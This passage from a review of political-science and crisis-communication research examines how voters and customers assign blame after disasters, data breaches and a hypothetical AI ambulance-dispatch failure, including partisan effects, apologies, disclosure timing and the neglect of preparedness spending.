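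A bad response can also attract blame of its own. Mrs Keith blamed the river for the flood but was angry about the missing help, so any votes Bush's party lost over the refusal would have been punishment for the refusal itself. The company's week of silence in the invented ambulance case could be punished separately in the same way. Even if the governor in that case responded well, they would have more blame to overcome than a governor responding to a storm, because their own decision helped cause the harm.

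## The view that party loyalty and political messages decide who is blamed

Gasper and Reeves's estimates of how storms and federal aid affect votes average together counties that support the president and those that don't. An average loss close to zero could hide opposite reactions, with supporters forgiving the president for a storm and opponents punishing him for it. Heersink and colleagues tested for this kind of partisan retrospection, first after Hurricane Sandy and then in Gasper and Reeves's data.

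### The same storm in friendly and hostile counties

Hurricane Sandy struck the northeastern United States in late October 2012, days before President Barack Obama stood for re-election, and damaged or destroyed at least 650,000 houses. Little federal money could arrive before the vote, so voters had the disaster fresh in mind but little relief to judge. Most of what they heard about the response was good. Even Chris Christie, the Republican governor of New Jersey, who was campaigning for Obama's opponent, called it "wonderful".

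The researchers found damage in 332 counties and compared them with the rest of the country. They called a county co-partisan if Obama had won more than 55% of its vote in 2008, contra-partisan if he had won less than 45%, and swing if it fell between. "Friendly" and "hostile" are plainer words for the first two. Their model is roughly:

Obama's 2012 share = *a* × ln(damage per 10,000 residents) + *b* × ln(damage) in friendly counties + *c* × ln(damage) in swing counties + controls

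The controls include Obama's 2008 share, recent changes in income, unemployment and house prices, and the region. In the fullest version, *a*, the effect of damage in hostile counties, is −0.134, and *b*, how much that effect differs in friendly counties, is 0.125. The median damaged county had nearly $15,000 of damage per 10,000 residents, a figure whose natural logarithm is about 9.6. That much damage lowered Obama's vote share by about 1.3 percentage points in a hostile county and 0.1 in a friendly one, a gap of 1.2 points.

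The evidence for the gap between the two counties is stronger than for the change in either one. Without the adjustment for region, Obama lost about 0.7 points in the hostile county and gained 0.4 in the friendly one, so it is unclear whether his supporters rewarded him or just voted as they would have anyway. In some stricter versions of the analysis, the gap was not statistically significant.

The older data cover presidential elections from 1972 to 2004. Heersink and colleagues removed some duplicate records and let each effect vary with how the county had voted in the previous three elections. Their coefficients imply these changes in the vote for the president's party, in percentage points:

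| Event in the six months before the election | Hostile county | Swing county | Friendly county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median storm damage | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| One disaster declaration | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| One turn-down | −1.8 | −1.1 | +0.2 |

Declarations helped the president's party by similar amounts in all three kinds of county, which fits the attentive view. Party loyalty made a difference when the news was bad. Voters in hostile counties punished both the damage and the refusal of aid, while voters in friendly counties seemed to punish neither. The finding for friendly counties is uncertain, because when the researchers analysed each kind of county separately, the president lost votes after refusals in friendly counties too, though fewer.

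In the three elections in this period with a Democrat in the White House (1980, 1996 and 2000), the gap between friendly and hostile counties was reversed, although it was not statistically significant. This exception may be chance, since the usual gap appeared after Sandy under Obama, who was also a Democrat, but three elections are too few to tell.

After disasters, presidents mostly gained support in counties where they started ahead and lost it where they started behind. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the argument in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that disasters simply inform voters. If that argument applies to counties, the opposite should have happened.

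### What county totals can't show

A county hostile to the president still contains thousands of his supporters, so we can't tell from its total whose behavior changed. As in the mayoral elections, turnout alone could change the result. In a county where 400 of 1,000 voters back Obama, another 33 opponents turning out would account for the whole 1.3-point loss. His share could also fall by that much because his supporters stayed home, or because some of them turned against him, which would hardly be partisan blame.

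Heersink and colleagues accept that they can't separate these possibilities. They suspect that opponents focused on the storm, while supporters focused on the relief. They also cite a 2013 study by Chen of hurricane aid before the 2004 election, when the president was a Republican. People who had recently received federal money were more likely to vote, but only if they were registered Republicans. This suggests that turnout explains at least part of the pattern.

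### Party labels and job titles after Katrina

Experiments can observe individuals directly. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and federal, state and city officials were all criticized for the response. For *Assigning Blame*, Malhotra and Kuo (2006) surveyed 397 American adults from a nationally representative online panel the following May. Respondents ranked seven public officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and property damage in the city. Some saw the officials' party affiliations, some saw their job titles, and some saw both.

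Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposite party, while job titles led them towards more principled judgements based on what each official was supposed to do. A title indicates those duties, whereas a respondent who knows only that an official is a Democrat has little besides party loyalty on which to base a judgement.

According to a summary of earlier experiments in the online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011), party labels alone affected blame in only five of 14 cases in the Katrina study, and their effects were even weaker when people also saw job titles. The experiment split 397 people among several groups, so it could easily have missed modest effects in the other nine cases. Rankings also record only the order of blame, so someone who thinks all seven officials behaved disgracefully can produce the same list as someone who thinks only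 one did.

In *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, Malhotra (2008) found that Republicans and Democrats shifted their blame in the same direction after seeing officials' job titles, even though they disagreed sharply about what the federal government and the states should do in general.

A later experiment on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 complicates this. Republican and Democratic officials differ in more than party, so Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, asked about appointees whom presidents of both parties had nominated at different times. They could therefore truthfully link the same person to either party. Partisan bias was strongest for officials whose jobs were relevant to the attacks.

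This does not necessarily contradict the Katrina result, because the two experiments compared different things. The Katrina experiment tested whether knowing officials' jobs reduces the influence of party loyalty. The later one tested which officials attract the most partisan blame. An official with no connection to security gets little blame from anyone, which leaves little room for bias. Knowing officials' titles may help people identify who was responsible, but they may still disagree along party lines about how badly those officials did. In the ambulance case, voters of both parties might agree that the health regulator should have tested the update but disagree about whether its backlog was an excuse.

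Some kinds of information may do little to reduce partisan blame. An LSE blog post (2014) describes an experiment in which people kept blaming the rival party for a government failure after experts had said otherwise. One possible reason job titles had more effect is that they contain no judgment about who was at fault, whereas experts can say outright that it was people's own party. Other experiments that Heersink and colleagues cite suggest that partisans do change their minds when the evidence is clear enough.

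The influence of party cues also depends on how partisan the participants are. In the two experiments of *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate*, more than 6,000 American adults read detailed news articles about health-care changes. Switching the policy from more generous benefits to less generous ones moved opinion by 21% to 28% of the scale, while swapping which party supported it moved opinion by only 9% to 11%. The paper's appendix lists a 2003 study by Cohen in which party mattered more than policy. Its participants were students with extreme party loyalties, and swapping the parties moved their opinions by 25% to 43%, compared with 15% to 21% for changing the policy. These studies measured opinions about policy, not blame, but they are a reason to doubt that the loudest partisans after a disaster represent most people's views.

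### Officials who supply the explanation

Experimenters give participants neutral facts, but after a real disaster much of the information comes from people with careers to protect. After Katrina, national politicians argued that Louisiana had been slow to ask for help. Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues (2008) found in *Shifting the Blame* that this argument persuaded people. Those who followed the coverage more closely were more likely to believe that the state's failure to call for help had greatly delayed federal aid. The effect was strongest among Republicans, whose party held the presidency.

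This complicates the attentive view, which relies on voters noticing what officials did, because the people paying most attention were also the most exposed to one side's account of it. They may have been right, since a slow request could have caused a delay. It also isn't clear that the coverage persuaded them, because people who follow the news closely differ from others in many ways. But the federal system makes the argument easy to use, since the governor and the president can each point to the other's part in a delay.

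The political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell treat such disputes as a normal part of a crisis. In their account, officials and critics compete to get their own description of an event accepted. They argue over whether the event is serious, then over who caused it and whether existing policy should be kept. The outcome can end a career or change a law, so they choose descriptions partly for what they stand to gain.

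In the ambulance case, the company would most like people to call the deaths an accident, caused by a rare software fault that ordinary testing could not have caught. The regulator and the governor would also be happy with this explanation, since it would not require them to do anything. People would probably reject this explanation once they learned that the company had known about the fault for a week.

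Calling the deaths a failure of oversight draws attention to the untested update. This helps the governor's opponents, because the regulator is part of the governor's administration, and it helps the company a little, because the regulator shares the blame. The governor might also describe the deaths this way and sack the head of the regulator, but reporters might then ask who had paid for so few inspectors.

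A third group would call the deaths a symptom of cost-cutting, or of governments trusting AI too quickly. This explanation suits people who wanted the policy changed before anyone died, such as the dispatchers who lost their jobs. It can also suit the company, because if the whole industry tests its updates badly, this company looks typical, and the public may demand a new law instead of a penalty for one firm.

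It is harder to show that choosing the right description works. Pille and Prins (2018) studied how Dutch mayors explained riots in their towns and found no pattern linking a mayor's strategy to political success. *To blame or not to blame*, an account of the research from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, adds that the mayors who did well had nearly always admitted there was a crisis and blamed an outside cause or person. Both findings can be true if the mayors who did badly had often done the same. Events also limited what the mayors could say, because they could not credibly deny a widely reported crisis and official inquiries brought out facts they did not control.

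### Is blame for AI partisan yet?

Party loyalty can shape blame for an AI failure only if people connect the failure with a party, and in 2026 that connection was still weak. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% of American adults disapproved of President Donald Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party was better at handling it. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and most people in both parties wanted the government to treat human control of AI as a priority.

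Other polls that year had broadly similar results. In July, YouGov found that 68% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 13% chose the Democrats. If AI were a thoroughly partisan issue, one would expect fewer Republicans to choose the Democrats and a wider gap between the parties' supporters.

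Opinions of the government's role look more partisan. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, whereas Republicans had been the more doubtful party before. CBS News found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. The parties most likely switched because a Republican administration was now in charge. If so, a serious AI failure would probably divide them more over the regulator than over the company. Trump's 67% disapproval is not conclusive evidence on this point, because people who dislike a president tend to rate him poorly on everything.

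Democrats spent the 2026 midterm campaign trying to tie the technology industry to their opponents. *The AI Election* (2026), a study of campaign advertising by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, counted 136 races for federal office or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two Democratic advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. The most common themes in the 2026 advertisements were the cost of living and political corruption, although some candidates warned about the dangers of AI itself. The group argues that campaigns would not have bought so many advertisements without testing the message first. This is reasonable evidence of what the campaigns expected to work, but the study was written before the votes were counted, so it does not show whether the advertisements did work.

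The Democrats then won control of Congress by a wide margin, and commentators disagreed about how much AI had to do with it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), writing for the newsletter Transformer in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll is compatible with Hashim's conclusion, because a lifelong Democrat who was furious about a data centre could honestly call it a major factor and still have voted as usual.

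The results of individual races are just as hard to interpret. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's campaign groups lost, but a great many Republicans lost that night. Local ballot measures are better evidence, since voters could reject a data centre without voting against their party. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 such measures went against the industry. These results show hostility to AI companies as neighbours, which is different from blaming them for something their systems did.

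In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more congressional oversight and enforcement under the new Congress. It advises AI companies to check that any voluntary promises match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The resulting inquiries could give both parties new material for arguments about who failed.

Neither Hashim nor WilmerHale isolates the effect of any AI incident on the vote. Doing so would be difficult because a failure in a widely used AI system may reach every county at once, whereas Sandy spared some counties, which researchers could compare with the damaged ones. Researchers would do better to interview the same people before and after an incident, or to repeat the Katrina experiment with an AI failure and vary the party of the official in charge.

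## Does admitting fault and repairing harm lower blame?

Officials who compete to explain a disaster usually try to shift the blame, which political scientists call blame deflecting. They can also accept it, which is called blame claiming. Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here*, tested which choice serves a leader better.

### Four invented crises

Miller and Reeves wrote short stories about a flood, a bridge collapse, a state budget shortfall and a heat wave. In one version of the bridge story, a highway bridge collapses, federal investigators report that state officials had known for years it was in poor condition, and critics blame the governor. Participants then read one of three statements. In the control version, the governor promises to review the state's bridges and make repairs. In the second, he also says that he is ultimately responsible for the safety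 of the roads and accepts blame for his role. In the third, he denies responsibility and blames the state's transportation department. The governor promises repairs in all three statements, so they differ only in what he says about blame.

The paper's *Supplemental Information* describes the samples and gives the full results. In January 2018, 1,945 members of a nationally representative American panel judged the mayor in the flood story. About 880 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged the other three leaders in October 2017. Participants said whether they approved of the leader's handling of the crisis and whether they would vote for him. They also divided 100 points of blame among the leader and other officials and agencies. The table shows the change from the control version, in percentage points for approval and votes and in points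 out of 100 for blame.

| Crisis | Approval: accepts / deflects | Vote: accepts / deflects | Blame: accepts / deflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | +23 / −6* | +14 / −4* | −0.4* / +4.7 |
| Bridge collapse | +20 / −22 | +16 / −4* | +6.6 / −0.9* |
| Budget shortfall | +20 / −12 | +15 / −9 | +4.7 / −6.3 |
| Heat wave | +18 / −15 | +21 / −15 | +2.7* / +4.4 |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero.

After the bridge collapse, roughly half of the control group approved of the governor. Accepting blame raised his approval to about 70%, and deflecting it lowered his approval to about 30%.

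But accepting blame did not make people blame the leader less in any of the four stories, and in two it made them blame the leader more. Participants believed the governor's admission and blamed him more, yet they also supported him more. The bridge results imply that the extra blame lowered his approval by about 3 points, while the admission raised it by about 23.

Most of the gain seems to come from a better opinion of the leader. Participants rated each leader's intelligence, honesty, trustworthiness, competence and strength of leadership. Miller and Reeves estimate that higher ratings explain 41% of the gain in approval after the flood and between 74% and 83% in the other stories. These percentages are less certain than the effects in the table, because the researchers assigned the statements at random but not the ratings. Someone who liked the governor's statement may have given him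 high ratings on everything.

In further experiments, Miller and Reeves varied the number of deaths and the leader's party. They report that the advantage of accepting blame persisted, so it does not seem to depend on a mild crisis or a friendly audience.

They also tested a real case, the lead contamination of drinking water in Flint, Michigan. In March 2016, 851 people read about the contamination, and some also read that Governor Rick Snyder had declared that "the buck stops here with me" and taken "full responsibility to fix the problem". Blame claiming again helped, this time compared with saying nothing. But Snyder accepted a duty to repair the water system, not fault for the contamination, so a politician may be able to get much of the benefit without admitting very much.

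### Why politicians deflect blame anyway

Politicians avoid accepting blame, which is odd if accepting it works so well. The political scientist Kent Weaver gave the classic explanation in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians gain more by escaping blame than by claiming credit. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) sorts their methods into three groups: controlling the story, arranging for someone else to hold formal responsibility, and choosing policies that leave little to criticise.

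Two of Hood's three methods work mainly before anything goes wrong, and Miller and Reeves did not test them. Their experiments begin after a failure has become public and critics have blamed the leader. In the bridge, budget and heat wave stories, a report has also established what went wrong, which makes a denial look evasive. A leader facing vaguer accusations might do better by denying them or keeping quiet until the public loses interest.

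Deflecting can also reduce a leader's blame. In the budget shortfall story, it lowered the governor's blame by 6.3 points, although his approval still fell by 12 points. That governor blamed the state legislature, which had helped write the tax policies and which voters elect separately. In the bridge and heat wave stories, the leader blamed an agency of his own government, and his share of the blame did not fall. People may accept such a shift only when the other party is independent of the leader, although the experiments did not test this directly. If so, the governor in the invented ambulance case would do better to blame the company than the state's own health regulator.

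A politician who cares most about surviving an inquiry may accept some loss of approval in return for a smaller share of the blame. Participants in the experiments answered questions about an imaginary leader on a single day, so the results can't show which choice works better over a year of hearings and news coverage.

### Matching a company's response to the crisis

Companies have their own body of advice, much of it based on situational crisis communication theory, which the communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed. The theory holds that the threat to an organisation's reputation depends on how much responsibility people attribute to it. Schneider, Boman and Akin (2021) describe its three groups of crises, and Coombs recommends a different response to each:

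- **Victim crises:** An outsider or a natural event does the damage, as when a stranger poisons food on a shop's shelves. The company can deny that it was responsible.
- **Accidents:** The company causes harm without meaning to, for example through an unexpected equipment fault. It can explain why it had little control over the event.
- **Preventable crises:** The company knowingly took a risk or broke the rules. It should apologise and compensate people.

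Coombs says a company should first tell people how to protect themselves, whatever the type of crisis. People hold a company more responsible if it has had similar crises before or has a poor reputation, so such a company should respond as if the crisis were more serious. For example, it should apologize for an accident.

But the type of crisis can change as facts come out. In the ambulance case, what looked like an accident would become a preventable crisis once people learned that the company had stayed silent for a week. A company that knows damaging facts should therefore choose a response that fits what people will eventually learn.

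The theory claims that attributed responsibility harms a company's reputation and that a response matched to that responsibility protects it. Ma and Zhan's (2016) meta-analysis, *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, treats these as separate questions. Evidence for the first claim can't establish the second, because blame could damage a company's reputation in a way that no statement can repair. The direction of cause and effect in the first claim is also uncertain, since people who already dislike a company may be quicker to hold it responsible.

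Some responses seem to lower blame itself. *Narratives as viable crisis response strategies* reports an experiment in which participants saw a news interview with a spokesperson for a company in a scandal, who answered with a relevant story, an irrelevant story or plain information. Relevant stories and plain information reduced blame. This fits the Path Model of Blame, since a relevant answer can change people's beliefs about the company's duty and capacity to prevent the harm. An apology doesn't give people this kind of reason to think the company is less at fault.

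Gunia points out in *The blame-taker's dilemma* that an apology both accepts responsibility and expresses regret, and that people often do one without the other. When Gunia asked consultants about failures they had experienced at work, few accepted blame, though recognised leaders did so more often than others. Other consultants from the same firm then judged someone who had either accepted blame or expressed remorse for these failures, and they clearly preferred the person who accepted blame. A further study found the same preference, and explained it by the fact that accepting blame did more than expressing remorse to establish the person's good character. This is close to Miller and Reeves's explanation for why voters reward leaders who accept blame.

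### Telling people before someone else does

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". In mock trials run by Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), the fact did less harm when the client's own lawyer raised it first. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) tested the same idea on organisations and found that people rated an organisation as more credible when it announced its own crisis than when someone else did. This may make people readier to believe the organisation's explanation, though greater credibility is not the same as less blame.

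A 2018 study by Muzatko and Bansal found that companies that delayed announcing a data breach, in which outsiders get hold of personal information that an organisation stores, were likely to lose more trust than those that disclosed it immediately. *Public exposure and responses to data breaches in Australia* (Biddle, Gray and McEachern, 2022) cites this finding.

However, companies often can't speak first. A Verizon report cited by the research organisation RAND found that outsiders discovered 70% to 80% of breaches. Companies also have to choose between speed and accuracy, because the number of people affected is rarely clear on the first day. If a company announces a low figure and then raises it, people may suspect it was hiding the truth.

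### Equifax, 2017

Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, keeps records of people's borrowing and sells them to lenders. Its breach shows how a company can disclose a failure, apologise for it and offer a remedy, and handle each step badly:

- **March 2017:** The developers of Apache Struts, a widely used piece of web software, announce a serious flaw and release a repair. Equifax tells its staff to install it, but nobody does so on the website where consumers dispute errors in their records.
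- **May:** Attackers begin using the flaw to steal data.
- **29 July:** Equifax notices suspicious traffic, and it takes the website offline the next day.
- **7 September:** Equifax tells the public, 40 days after noticing the attack. It says that the breach may affect 143 million Americans, a figure it later raises to about 147 million, and offers a year of free credit monitoring, which warns people if someone borrows in their name.
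- **26 September:** The chief executive, Richard Smith, steps down.
- **3 October:** Smith apologises at a congressional hearing and accepts responsibility. He also says that an employee failed to pass on the instruction to repair the software.
- **July 2019:** Equifax agrees to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle with federal agencies and most of the states.

The free monitoring made matters worse at first. Its terms appeared to stop people who signed up from suing, until Equifax removed the clause after complaints. The company's Twitter account also directed some people to an imitation of its help site. The public saw a late disclosure, a flawed remedy, and an apology that accepted blame but also deflected some of it. Nobody can say how much each added to the anger.

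The settlement's compensation also fell short of what many people expected. Those who already had credit monitoring could ask for up to $125 in cash instead, but the fund for these payments initially held $31 million, enough to pay the full amount to 248,000 people, fewer than one in 500 of those affected.

Like the patients in the ambulance case, most victims could not punish Equifax by switching to a competitor, because they had never chosen it. Its main customers were lenders. Many people affected by an AI system that their employer, hospital or government buys would be in the same position, so sales figures for such companies are weak evidence of whether the public blames them.

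### Blame, trust and lost customers

Most people stay with an organisation after a data breach, even when they can leave. Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016), in *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, surveyed 2,038 American adults in 2015. Of the 998 who had ever received notice of a breach, 11% said they had stopped dealing with the organisation after the most recent one, and 23% said they had given it less business. Another 65% said the breach had made no difference, and 1% said they had given the organisation more business.

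Some people had no realistic way to leave, so staying does not show that they hardly blamed the companies. One respondent said they could not change their health insurance, and another's employer had suffered the breach. People whose card details were stolen were more likely to leave or cut back than people who lost health information (37% against 27%), probably because it is easier to change shops than doctors.

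Satisfaction with the response did not guarantee loyalty either. In the same survey, 77% were satisfied with how the organisation had responded, but 34% left or cut back their business, so at least 11% did so despite being satisfied. They may have thought the organisation handled the breach well but should never have let it happen, or they may just have been more careful about where they used their cards.

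Asked which responses would satisfy them, people favoured practical steps. Making sure a similar breach could not happen again would highly satisfy 68%, free credit monitoring 64% and immediate notice 63%. All three came ahead of money for the inconvenience. Simply apologising was among the least satisfying options, along with donating to organisations that promote cybersecurity.

This does not contradict Miller and Reeves. In their study, every leader promised to fix the problem, and any admission of fault was added to that promise. A bare apology includes neither. The survey also asked people what they would like, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that gives different customers different responses and tracks what they do. For instance, some people who want free monitoring will never sign up for it. One respondent turned it down because "I did not trust the company anymore."

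Less blame, more trust and fewer lost customers are therefore three different results. A company can keep its customers because they cannot easily leave, as was often true of Ablon and colleagues' respondents. It can also regain trust by fixing its systems while everyone still considers it at fault for the failure. Research on companies' finances and reputations is also hard to interpret. Biddle and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Makridis in which firms' measured reputation rose by 26% to 29% after an average breach but fell by 5% to 9% after the largest and most prominent ones. Most breaches probably go unnoticed, so the average rise more likely reflects something else about the firms than customers' reaction to the breach.

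### Optus, 2022

On 22 September 2022, Optus, Australia's second-largest mobile carrier, announced that a breach had exposed the personal information of up to 9.8 million people, including, for many of them, passport, driving licence or public health insurance numbers. The company said it had been the target of a cyberattack, which would make it a victim in Coombs's terms. But the home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, put the responsibility squarely on the company, according to SBS's *Optus data breach*, and said elsewhere that the breach should not have occurred. The Queensland Government's *Optus data breach* later attributed it to a "cyber maintenance failure", which sounds much more like a preventable crisis.

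Optus gave the most affected customers a year of free credit monitoring. The federal government arranged for people to replace passports and health cards for free. It also changed the rules so that Optus could share customers' identity numbers with banks to help them watch for fraud.

Biddle and colleagues at the Australian National University happened to ask a national panel about data privacy in August, before the Optus breach, and repeated the questions in October, after it. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust in telecommunications companies to keep data private fell from 4.56 to 4.08. Trust in the federal government went from 6.06 to 5.99, a difference small enough to be chance. Trust also fell for universities, online shops and the national statistics office, which had no connection to Optus. Either the breach made people warier in general, or something else lowered trust between the two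 surveys.

The panel rated telecommunications companies as a group, so its answers don't measure how far trust in Optus fell. Rivals do not seem to have lost as much trust. Roy Morgan's *A majority of Australians have no trust in telcos* reports a quick text-message poll in which more people said they trusted Telstra than distrusted it. Telstra, the country's largest carrier, is normally deeply distrusted, so it appears to have benefited.

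None of this measures blame directly, because the panel did not divide responsibility for the Optus breach between the company and the government. The closest question was about who should answer for a serious data breach in general. In October, after the Optus breach, 79% said the head of a commercial company should be held personally responsible, and 68% of a separate group said the same about the head of a government agency.

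Australians also wanted the government to do more. Between October 2021 and October 2022, the share who thought it should regulate companies' use of data rose from 84% to 91%, and the share who thought consumers were responsible for keeping their own data secure fell from 63% to 47%. The Optus breach may not explain all of this, since Australia elected a new government in May 2022 and the health insurer Medibank disclosed a large breach that October. Still, the answers suggest that people can give a government a larger duty without trusting it less. If the government accepts that duty and another breach follows, a minister will find it harder to put all the responsibility on the company.

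### What an admission can cost in court

Accepting blame can expose a company to legal risk, which did not arise in Miller and Reeves's experiments. In American courts, people suing a company can generally use its statements as evidence against it. If the ambulance company admitted that it should have warned the state, the families' lawyers could read that admission to the jury. Under joint and several liability, admitting even a small share of the fault could be very expensive. Many liability insurance policies also forbid the customer to admit fault without the insurer's consent.

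Most American states have laws that stop some apologies from being used in court as evidence of fault. Many of these laws cover only medical staff, and many protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. British Columbia's Apology Act (2006) bars courts from using an apology as evidence of liability, even if it admits fault. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of redress is not by itself an admission of negligence.

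Where the law protects only expressions of sympathy, companies have an incentive to say they are sorry for what people have suffered and nothing more. Gunia's consultants valued this half of an apology less than the other, and it resembles the bare apology that did not impress Ablon and colleagues' respondents.

Repairs are legally safer than admissions. American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence, partly so that companies will not delay fixing dangerous products. Breach victims most often ask companies to fix the problem and tell them at once how to protect themselves, and a company can do both without saying who was at fault. Silence is also legally risky. By 2015, all but three American states required companies to notify people of data breaches, and a company that hides a failure to avoid one lawsuit can face another over the delay.

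## Does the public blame or reward what it cannot see?

Breach notification laws exist partly because people can't react to a failure they have never heard of. People also tend not to notice successful prevention, since a levee that holds doesn't make the news. Officials may therefore get credit for disaster relief but none for work that would have made it unnecessary. The main test of this is Healy and Malhotra's 2009 study of federal disaster spending.

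### Relief, preparedness and the presidential vote

The study combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and estimates of disaster damage. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness spending included flood control, hurricane planning and training for firefighters. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

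Their model is roughly:

vote share of the president's party = *a* × ln(damage + 1) + *b* × ln(relief + 1) + *c* × ln(preparedness + 1) + *d* × previous vote share + controls

The amounts are dollars per resident over the three years before the election, and the controls include fixed effects for each county and year, as in Gasper and Reeves's model. In a fuller version of the model, *b* is 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per resident gains the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. The effect of preparedness, *c*, is −0.136, too small to distinguish from zero.

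Voters' apparent reward for relief spending may partly reflect political targeting. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of their previous vote that went to the president's party. The model adjusts for that earlier vote, but presidents could also have sent money to places where their support was already growing.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated what preparedness was worth:

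1. Spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the extra 1% saved about $49.4 million.
3. The extra 1% cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in one cycle.
4. The benefits continue after that cycle. If they fade by 6% a year and future savings are discounted by 4% a year, each dollar saves about $15 in total.

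The standard error of the first estimate implies that a dollar could have saved anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in one cycle. The estimates are also averages for past projects, and the next project might be less useful if the government has already built the most urgent ones.

### What an official with a fixed budget would do

Suppose a president has $10 per person to spend on disasters in a county of 100,000 people, 40,000 of whom vote. By the formula above, spending it all on relief gains the president's party 1.09 points compared with spending nothing. Spending half on relief and half on preparedness gains 0.81 points. Compared with spending it all on relief, the split loses the party about 110 votes and eventually spares the county about $7.5 million of damage.

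Voters give back almost none of those votes when the damage doesn't happen. If the county would otherwise have suffered $116 of damage per person, the average before the 2004 election, the damage avoided in the next election cycle would gain about nine votes. Even that is generous, because the estimated effect of damage on votes is too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the saving would also come under a later president.

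The temptation to neglect preparedness weakens as relief spending grows, because each extra dollar of relief wins fewer votes than the one before. Before the 2004 election, relief averaged $68 a head. A president who moved one of those dollars to preparedness would have lost fewer than three votes in this county. Presidents could therefore have spent more on preparedness without losing many votes, but they had no electoral reason to. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar of preparedness per American, about $291 million in all, would have brought a net benefit of roughly $4 billion.

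The governor in the ambulance case had a similar choice. With money for more inspectors, the regulator might have cleared its backlog and caught the faulty update, but voters would probably never have heard about the deaths this prevented.

### Short-sighted voters, or uninformed ones?

Voters could be short-sighted because they forget the past or because they care too little about the future. Healy and Malhotra mainly tested for forgetting. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so they conclude that forgetting probably does not explain their results. They also looked at preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, in case voters could not tell which president deserved the credit. Those projects won no votes either, but that result is also consistent with voters caring too little about the future, since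 such voters would ignore even a finished levee.

*Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) came closer to measuring concern for the future. It asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The most patient respondents gave preparedness only about $2 million more than the least patient. Whether respondents had lived through a disaster made no measurable difference to how they divided the money.

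Their experiments tested whether people simply don't know that preparedness works. One group read that experts thought more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. A second group read about the kinds of relief a government can offer. A third group read neither message and allocated an average of $44.4 million to preparedness. The Katrina message raised this by $5.25 million, or about 12%, while the relief message had no detectable effect.

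In another experiment, respondents considered a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage. The researchers randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support, on a scale where 100 is the strongest, was about 68 at the lowest price and 63 at the highest. Support at the middle price did not clearly differ from support at the highest.

Ignorance of the benefits therefore explains some of the opposition, but probably not most of it. People who had just read the figure about Katrina still left half the money for relief. There was also less opposition than the election results suggest. Even respondents who had not read the figure gave preparedness almost half the budget, while the federal government had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness.

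Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters like prevention but rarely learn which officials provided it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. People also put prevention first in a 2023 survey of 2,104 people, so the preference was not just a reaction to the height of the Covid-19 pandemic.

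Each respondent in 2021 also judged four imaginary governors seeking re-election. Two differed only in whether they had increased spending on prevention, and the other two only in whether they had increased spending on relief. Respondents read that the increases had required higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It also raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

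The survey told every respondent what these governors had done, an advantage that real governors lack. Most respondents were also not waiting for relief payments. Ballot measures also tell people about the spending, but they record real votes. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022, and voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. This is evidence that prevention is not unpopular, but 11 cases are too few to show that it is unusually popular.

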